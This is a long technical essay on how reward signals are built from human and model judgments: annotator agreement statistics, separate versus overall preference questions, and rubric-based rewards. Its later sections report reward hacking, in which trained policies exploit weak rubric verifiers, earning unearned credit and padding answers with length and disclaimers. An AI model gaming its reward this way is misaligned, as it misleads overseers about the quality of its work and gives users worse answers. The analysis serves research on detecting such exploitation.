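Suppose a hundred annotators read a confident, false answer about ibuprofen, and ninety call it accurate. Their *agreement* is high. *Stability* is whether each annotator would give the same verdict next week. *Coherence* is whether one annotator's answers to different questions fit together, so that someone who finds an answer better on every attribute also prefers it overall. *Validity* is whether the verdicts track what the question is about, which here is the answer's accuracy. The ninety are wrong here, even if their verdicts are also stable and coherent.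 Most published figures measure only agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who guess will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, the usual correction for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. To calculate p_e, one multiplies the two annotators' rates for each label and adds the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

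*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each item, one calculates the fraction of annotator pairs that agree. If four people split three to one, three of the six pairs agree. The average of this fraction over all items is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squared overall shares of the labels.

The correction makes a large difference to the figures from Fine-Grained RLHF. Wu and colleagues had two workers mark errors in each of 300 answers. The workers agreed on whether an answer was incomplete 85% of the time. But workers marked 75% of all answers incomplete, so two people who each picked a random three quarters would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.6. One can estimate kappa for the other two types of error in the same way:

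| Question | Raw agreement | Share with an error | Chance agreement | Kappa, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this part of a sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Does this sentence contain a factual error? | 92% | 32% | 57% | 0.82 |
| Is this answer incomplete? | 85% | 75% | 62.5% | 0.60 |

These are rough estimates because the error rates come from the full dataset or the training labels, not from the 300 answers that two workers marked. The kappa for factual errors is probably too high. The training labels leave out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. If those sentences count as free of factual errors, the error rate is lower and chance agreement is higher, which lowers kappa. With an error rate of 20%, kappa would be 0.75.

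Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better, which they attribute to the more concrete definitions of the errors. But comparing the raw percentages is unfair. Workers could call two answers equally good, and they seem to have done so about one time in eight, judging by how many pairs remained after the researchers dropped ties. With three options, chance agreement is only about 40%, so 76% agreement on overall choices would be as impressive as 85% on completeness. The researchers had also selected their 15 workers, from about 70 submissions, for how well they marked errors, and hadn't screened them for the overall comparisons they went on to make.

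Kappa can mislead in the other direction when almost every item has the same label. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. A rubric item that nearly every response meets can have the same problem, even if annotators are careful.

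### Separate questions about helpfulness and safety

The best-known evidence for splitting the question comes from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then collected one overall preference for answers from the same round of training. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness, 66.5% on harmlessness and 61.7% on the overall preference. If there were no ties and each answer was equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50% and the kappas would be about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The kappas for the separate questions are considerably higher than for the overall preference, though none of the three is high.

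When the researchers inspected a tenth of the work, their approval rate also fell, from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with a single overall question. The 90% figure partly reflects their acceptance rule, since they accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. Even so, workers' answers to the overall question fell short of that standard.

Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that workers might struggle to understand the "artificially decoupled" dimensions behind the separate questions, so they wrote a guide that explained the difference with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept only 70, requiring each to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The agreement figures therefore show how consistently selected and trained workers answer. A guide on how to weigh safety against helpfulness might have raised agreement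 on the single question as well.

Much of the extra disagreement on the single question may come from that weighing. Many of the prompts were requests for something harmful, where complying is more helpful and refusing is safer. Two people can agree on both facts and still choose differently. For example, two patients with the earlier weightings of accuracy, warmth and shortness, (3, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2), give identical replies to all three all-else-equal questions but prefer different answers overall. Asking only the separate questions would raise their agreement from 0% to 100% without resolving their dispute. Instead, the designer would settle it by choosing the weights or, in Safe RLHF, the limit on harm.

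Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same pairs, which is the right design for comparing them. They then trained three models on each kind and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from:

| Starting model | Single preference: helpful | Single preference: harmless | Separate preferences: helpful | Separate preferences: harmless |
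|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences gave better results in all six comparisons, though the first difference in harmlessness is tiny. But the training algorithm also changed. The models with single preferences were trained with ordinary RLHF, and those with separate preferences with Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm during training. Isolating the effect of the questions would require combining the separate preferences with a fixed weight and using the same algorithm for both kinds of data.

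Agreement in this dataset was between 82% and 88% for crowdworkers, inspectors, managers, researchers and GPT-4, much higher than in Dai and colleagues' work. These rates measure agreement across roles, not across different questions. The judgments also weren't independent, because annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis before deciding. Two people who follow the same suggestion will agree whether or not it's right. Annotators could also withdraw pairs that depended on personal taste, which removes the cases where preferences differ.

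"Helpfulness" was itself a broad question, and the guidelines for answering it put accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information, then how well the answer followed instructions. Some of the agreement on such a question comes from this rule, which the researchers chose.

### When annotators mark different things

The text-span study seems to show the opposite. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators judge the same 100 items. Fleiss' kappa for choosing the better answer was 0.47. If each answer was equally likely to win, that means about 74% of pairs of annotators agreed. Agreement on which exact passages to highlight and which reasons to tick was negligible. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on exactly where an error began and ended, so they scored whole sentences and parts of sentences.

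CH-Wang and colleagues reply that annotators who mark different passages aren't necessarily disagreeing. Nobody had asked them to label everything good or bad in an answer, and an annotator might endorse a colleague's mark if asked. A small calculation supports them. Suppose an answer has ten faults that everyone would recognize, and each annotator marks five at random. On average, two annotators will both mark a quarter of the faults and both skip another quarter. They agree on half the faults, as expected by chance, so kappa is 0 even though they don't dispute any of them.

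The reply is plausible but needs testing. A researcher could show each annotator the others' marks and ask which ones they accept. The closest evidence comes from *The human-authorship halo* (2025), in which people and language models read written reasons for judgments of literary style and recorded which criteria each one mentioned. Two human coders often disagreed about whether a criterion was present, with kappas of 0.34 for natural voice and 0.27 for novelty. But when the human and model coders both found a criterion, they almost always agreed on whether the comment was favorable, with weighted kappas (which give partial credit for near misses) of 0.94 to 1.00. Identifying the criterion was harder than judging whether the comment was favorable, although coding someone else's reasons is a different task from finding faults oneself.

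The effect of omissions depends on what the designer does with unmarked text. CH-Wang and colleagues train only on repairs of passages that someone disliked, so overlooking a fault loses a training pair but doesn't create a false one. Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark every error and labeled the remaining text "no error", so each overlooked falsehood trains the reward model to treat a false sentence as correct.

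### Evidence from scoring essays and products

Teachers face the same choice between one overall grade and a list of criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers to tasks that required critical reasoning about online sources. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. They agreed more on the overall assessment, and those ratings were reliable. The researchers suggest that the economics raters differed among themselves in what they expected from the students' statements.

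Unreliable parts can produce a reliable whole because errors partly cancel. Suppose each of k criteria is an imperfect sign of the same underlying quality, and two raters' scores on any one criterion have a correlation of r. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their totals is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing. If r is only 0.2, the total of ten criteria has a correlation of 0.71. A rater who forms an overall impression may average over many small signs in much the same way.

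This helps explain why the essay results differ from those in Safe RLHF. A good essay tends to do well on most criteria, so raters can disagree about several of them and still give the same grade. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so in Safe RLHF the overall question adds disagreement about which matters more. If so, splitting the question raises agreement when the parts conflict and lowers it when each part is a noisy measure of the same quality. Accuracy and completeness may often resemble the essay criteria, while accuracy and brevity are more like helpfulness and harmlessness.

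Market researchers use *conjoint analysis* to estimate how much weight people give each attribute of a product without asking about each one separately. People choose between whole products whose attributes have been varied independently, and the researcher uses regression to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the choices. Nobody has to ignore a car's price while judging its color, and the choices include the trade-offs that all-else-equal questions leave out. The method is harder to apply to text because, as described earlier, a designer can't vary completeness and length as freely as a car's price and color.

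*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applied a similar regression to ordinary responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own earlier queries, where one answer in each pair used personal details that the assistant had stored about them. A language model proposed features that might explain their choices, such as the relevance of those details, and the researchers fitted a weight for each feature. The fitted model predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. The individual weights are less trustworthy than the predictions because the features were not varied independently.

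A designer can also list the criteria and still ask for one overall judgment. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators the qualities a user would want in each case and a guideline written for that pair of answers, then asked which answer was better. They chose comparisons over separate scores because they found it impractical to hold both human and model annotators to a shared standard. Comparisons partly avoid this problem because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still rank two answers in the same order.

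### Asking the same person twice

Some of the disagreement between annotators may come from individuals answering inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first rated one answer much better and 59% where they had rated it slightly better, though with so few comparisons that gap could easily be due to chance. The questions were the participants' own, so one might have expected unusually firm preferences.

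A rate of 68% is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a moderate preference. In that model, a reward difference of about 1.4 means a person picks the better answer 80% of the time. If their choices are independent, they give the same verdict twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people who shared this preference would also agree only 68% of the time. Dai and colleagues' workers agreed at rates between 62% and 69%, so much of their disagreement might come from individual workers answering inconsistently, though the tasks were very different. The retest covered only overall preferences, so it doesn't show whether people answer more consistently about a single attribute.

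Small changes in wording test whether annotators' ratings are coherent as well as stable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the 0-to-100 harm ratings that each annotator had given to differently worded requests with the same meaning in an existing dataset. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording. When one request in a pair was clearly more harmful, annotators put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points only 8% of the time. They were thus better at ordering requests than at giving equivalent ones the same number, which is a point in favor of comparisons.

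### Judging one attribute while ignoring the rest

An all-else-equal question about ordinary responses assumes that people can judge one quality without being influenced by the others. A *halo effect*, in which an impression of one quality affects judgments of another, breaks this assumption. In a clear example from experiments by Hosking and colleagues, workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Asking for overall preferences didn't avoid the problem, because people preferred more assertive outputs and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies.

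One published example from PKU-SafeRLHF may also involve a halo effect. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators labeled the second answer both less harmful and more helpful. But when Dai and colleagues illustrated separate judgments, they expected the answer that complied with a harmful request to count as more helpful. The annotators in the bribery case may have thought that good legal advice helps the user more, or the first answer's harm may have made it seem less helpful to them, and the label would be the same in both cases.

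Halo effects are hard to detect from agreement because they can raise it. In the earlier example of feature questions, people who didn't care about length split evenly on which answer had the better length, so two of them agreed half the time and kappa was 0. If 73% of them instead say the accurate, long answer has the better length because they like its accuracy, agreement rises to 61% and kappa to 0.21. The question looks more reliable, but a reward model trained on the replies would give length one point of reward when its true value is zero.

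Asking different people about each attribute may not remove the effect, since everyone still reads the whole response. A better check is to ask which of two responses is more accurate when they state the same facts in different tones. If people choose the more confident one, their judgments of accuracy partly reflect tone. The designer has to suspect that tone matters before running this check.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

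All these figures rest on the assumption that annotators have preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on decades of survey research, argue is often untrue. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated replies. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments from 1971, for example, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher number when they rated the two. If the same happens when annotators judge responses, one person can give opposite labels in comparisons and ratings.

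Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a large public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as showing no real attitude and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot.

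Those percentages cover only ratings that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also used content to classify the ratings, treating wild variation on a routine greeting as a sign of no attitude and variation on a controversial topic as a sign of a constructed preference. Their finding that generic content produced only non-attitudes therefore follows largely from their definitions.

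Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. In the dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher. They see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency. But annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 may look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary, in which case filtering on consistency would select severe annotators instead of careful ones.

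The researchers consider the objection that a better statistical model could account for the noise. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But they think a designer should distinguish a weak preference from no preference, and both from an answer that depends on wording. They also accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They say it is still an open question whether filtering out the doubtful answers would produce a better reward model.

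One problem they describe is that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. A narrower question, such as which answer is more informative, removes that ambiguity. But the more questions annotators get, the more likely they are to have no view on some of them. If every pair comes with six feature questions, some replies will be guesses. Guesses that split evenly mostly add noise, but if annotators guess based on their overall impression of a response (a halo effect), the reward model learns a false preference. Survey researchers have found that adding a "don't know" option changes results dramatically, and one would be easy to add here.

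A forced choice can also hide that several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. The researchers argue that picking a single winner discards answers that are valid from another point of view. For instance, people may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

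People accepted 65% of all responses. If each acceptance had been an independent random event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority winners, so the observed 79% isn't evidence that people agreed about which responses were acceptable. The overall acceptance rate is more informative because it shows that these people usually found more than one response good enough. A forced choice between two acceptable responses would therefore often have recorded a slight preference, or no preference, as a clear win.

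## How policies exploit rewards built from lists of criteria

Most of the experiments so far used a few fixed attributes, such as relevance, accuracy and completeness. Researchers now often train policies on *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt at a time. During training, a model called the *verifier* judges which criteria each response meets. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, rubrics can grade the reasoning behind answers that a program can check. They can also supply a reward when no program can check the answer, which is harder.

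### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the list is. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allow criteria that describe faults. These have negative weights, and a response that avoids the fault earns the weight's absolute value. The divisor is then the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

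A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Full answer with dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says it can weaken some blood pressure medicines | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist first | 4 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests skipping blood pressure tablets | −5 | Not met | Met |

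The short answer earns (5 + 4 + 2 + 5)/20 = 0.80, and the full one earns 15/20 = 0.75. The full answer scores slightly lower only because it includes the dangerous advice. If the rubric's author had not thought of the last criterion, the short answer would score 0.73 and the full one 1.

These criteria resemble all-else-equal judgments, but a verdict on a criterion only measures an attribute of the response. The rubric's author decides whether that attribute raises or lowers the reward, and by how much. When the author is a language model, as in most of these studies, the reward may not contain any human judgments.

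The sum also gives each criterion a fixed weight, whatever else the answer contains. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, object that fixed weights fail to capture correlations among the parts of the reward. Fixed weights also can't capture conditional preferences, such as the patient's wish for wrong answers to be short. A rubric writer can put a condition into a single criterion, but has to foresee every combination that needs one. For example, one of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, for a question about treating severe acidosis, deducts a point if the answer gives the full calculated dose without mentioning the risk of correcting the acidosis too quickly.

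The biggest difference between an all-else-equal preference and a rubric is in how each handles qualities it leaves out. Someone who prefers complete answers, all else equal, hasn't said whether they would want a complete answer that rambles. A rubric with a criterion for completeness but none for rambling still scores that answer, giving the rambling zero weight.

### Comparisons with overall scores

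Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 health questions. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from a model | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
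| Rating guided by a rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating guided by a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Only rewards that had the same information can be compared fairly. In those comparisons, rubrics added about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one. The rubric writer's knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the policy still scored 31.9% when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without reference answers.

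However, all three rubric-based rewards in the table came from a judge that read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts, and that fixed weighted sums could be brittle. The best result therefore came from a holistic judgment guided by a good rubric. A generic rubric used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each question.

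HealthBench also scores answers by counting criteria, which favors a policy that learned to meet criteria. The gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on overall ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. The benefit also varied with the judge. In another set of runs, scored on synthetic medical data, rubrics raised the score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, but by only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter version.

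Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with ratings from a prompted model, which isn't the same as a reward model trained on people's choices. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made that comparison. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests. A 72-billion-parameter model scored two responses on each item from 0 to 100, with help from small programs for things like word counts. The response with the higher weighted average became the winner, and the policy learned from these pairs with DPO. For the baselines, an existing reward model or the same large model without a checklist picked the winners:

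| What picked the winners | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Large model, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Large model with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses satisfy explicit requirements, and the checklist scored highest on both. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests, and the Skywork reward model scored highest on both after adjustments for style on Arena-Hard and length on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too strong, although the checklist was the only method that improved on the original model in every column and didn't lower its scores on a fifth test. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison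 because they use the same judge. There, the checklist helped on all four tests. It still helped on FollowBench when the researchers left out the programs, scoring 73.8.

The checklists also lacked a criterion about addressing the request directly. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the response it was supposed to give, so Viswanathan and colleagues had to add that criterion to every list.

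Later systems mix the two formats. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the differences between two responses, writes criteria for those differences, and compares the responses on each criterion from −2 to 2. This is closer to a comparison on one attribute than to a checklist. Jia and colleagues report stable gains from using this method in place of an ordinary reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds an overall rating to the rubric score because criteria scored separately can miss how the parts of a response work together. On RewardBench 2, adding the rating raised one judge's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on whole-response comparisons scored 84.1% on the same test and did slightly better than the mixed reward on a second test. Policies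 trained with the mixed reward also improved, but the main results don't include a policy trained on the rubric score or the overall rating alone.

### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

A policy can raise a rubric reward without meeting more criteria by learning to write answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. To measure how often this happened, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. They compared both verifiers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both.

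Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the verifier had just begun to give credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 4 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with a weight of 4. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%.

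| Domain | Weak verifier, start to end | Strong verifier, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, the panel judged most of the weak verifier's new credits to be wrong. The weak verifier's reward kept rising, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts leveled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits in medicine that the panel judged wrong again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

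Some of this would happen without exploitation. A policy's answers change between checkpoints, so a verifier that makes mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria it didn't credit before, even if the policy has learned nothing. According to the panel, the original policy met about 25% of the medical criteria by weight. In a separate test on that policy's answers, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. We can estimate from these figures that it would credit about 28% of the criteria and that 37% of those credits would be wrong, close to the 39% at the start of training. The same calculation for the strong verifier gives 18%, in the middle of its range.

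In medicine, then, the strong verifier's flat rate may be ordinary error, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe it as hacking that remains. In science, both verifiers' rates were higher than the 43% for the weak one and 17% for the strong one that this calculation predicts. The weak verifier's rate may also have risen because, once a policy has learned the criteria it can actually meet, mistakes make up more of the newly credited criteria. The growing gap between the two rewards is better evidence that the policy was exploiting the verifier.

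HealthBench provides an external check. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain but ending well above where it began. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

The researchers also compared verdicts from the panel members and both verifiers with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. They used macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak verifier therefore seems worse, but these scores give no particular reason to side with the panel when the strong verifier disagrees with it.

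### Three kinds of mistaken verdict

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the rejected credits by the kind of mistake involved. The examples here are about ibuprofen:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning about blood pressure and advice to ask a pharmacist, but the answer has only the warning. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires advice to ask a pharmacist, but the answer says only "it's best to check first". |
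| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires the statement that ibuprofen raises blood pressure, but the answer says only that it "can affect the circulation". |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly the same for both, in both domains and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these are general weaknesses of checking rubrics rather than quirks of one model. In nearly all the mistakes on compound criteria, the verifier accepted one required element and overlooked another. Compound criteria look avoidable, since the person writing the rubric can split one into two.

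GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, diagnosed each case and was told to explain why the verifier "was fooled". Cases where the panel was too strict would therefore also have ended up in one of these categories.

Other work supports the broader point that the verifier matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to test causes directly by giving a verifier a known bias and checking whether the policy learns to exploit it. It also lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that earlier studies found.

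A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This *self-internalization gap* shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the reward from the panel's verdicts (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked, while the verifier's own reward showed no sign of a problem.

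The same measurements show how much room for improvement remained. When the untrained policy could read the medical rubric, its answers met about 75% of the criteria by weight, twice the highest share reached by training with the weak verifier when the policy couldn't read the rubric. But the gap between these scores can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how close the policy has come to answers written to satisfy that rubric.

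### When the list is wrong

Even a verifier that applies every criterion correctly can reward bad answers if the criteria are flawed. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics gives four points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word comes from the question and is presumably a mistake for "emulsifiers". An answer that corrects the mistake might miss the points that an answer repeating it can earn.

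To look for errors of this kind, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Leaving out prompts where either judgment was a tie, the majority verdicts were:

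| | Original model preferred without the rubric | Trained policy preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model preferred with the rubric** | 51 | 8 |
| **Trained policy preferred with the rubric** | 304 | 69 |

The judges without the rubric also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
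| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers averaged 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. The rubrics may explain the added length. A model sorted their 12,956 criteria by type, and 90.2% of the weight was on *presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% was on *absence-based* criteria, which penalize false statements and other faults. Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

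Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it's much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. A yes-or-no criterion also penalizes only the first failure. If a rubric gives three points for having no false statements, a response loses all three for its first false statement and nothing more for the next ten. A policy that has already made one false statement can therefore keep adding doubtful claims, some of which may earn points by matching other criteria.

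Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Eat Your Precision* that policies trained to cover as much of the rubric as possible beat their starting model in only 10.6% of comparisons on one medical dataset and 22.1% on HealthBench.

### How far the preference for the original model can be trusted

The judges without a rubric still worked from a list of qualities, the five in the table above. They were also told to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Someone who wanted a thorough answer might weigh these qualities differently. The human experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study judged single criteria, so their verdicts don't show whether people would also prefer the original model's answers overall.

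Longer answers also explain part of the fall in correctness. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The answers contained more errors because they contained more claims. A patient who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements, but a correctness rating based on counting errors makes the policy look less reliable per claim than it was.

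The evidence for the explanation based on presence and absence is also only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the balance of the criteria and retraining. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria, and found a smaller disagreement. The overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. They see this as consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that balance can't explain the smaller fall. The policy was the same one, trained on the same unbalanced rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings never saw HealthBench's rubrics. The difference must come from something else, perhaps the questions.

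The verifier seems to have contributed to the decline too. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers trained each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the rating fell in all four runs. Some of the decline that remains with the strong verifier may come from its mistakes rather than from the list.

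Most importantly, nobody in this study trained a matching policy on overall ratings or whole-response comparisons. Such a policy might have become just as wordy, since ordinary reward models often favor length too. The study is good evidence that a policy can exploit a rubric even with a strong verifier, but it can't show whether rubrics are easier to exploit than holistic rewards. Gunjal and colleagues trained on both formats, but their main test was a rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained on both, and the better of their two reward models came out ahead on the more general tests they included. But they used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which gives a policy less opportunity to find and exploit gaps than repeated training on its own new answers.

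### What happens to an attribute nobody lists

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which optimizing a reward lowers the attributes that the reward omits. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximizes an objective that covers only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value.

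To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. The machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the objective, so the machine hadn't finished optimizing.

Suppose an answer has levels of completeness, safety and conciseness, none of them below 0, and its true quality is their sum. The squares of the three levels can't add up to more than 50, so each further improvement in one attribute takes up more of the budget. The reward counts only completeness and safety:

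| Stage | Completeness | Safety | Conciseness | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Early | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 8 | 12.2 |
| Later | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 9 | 12.1 |
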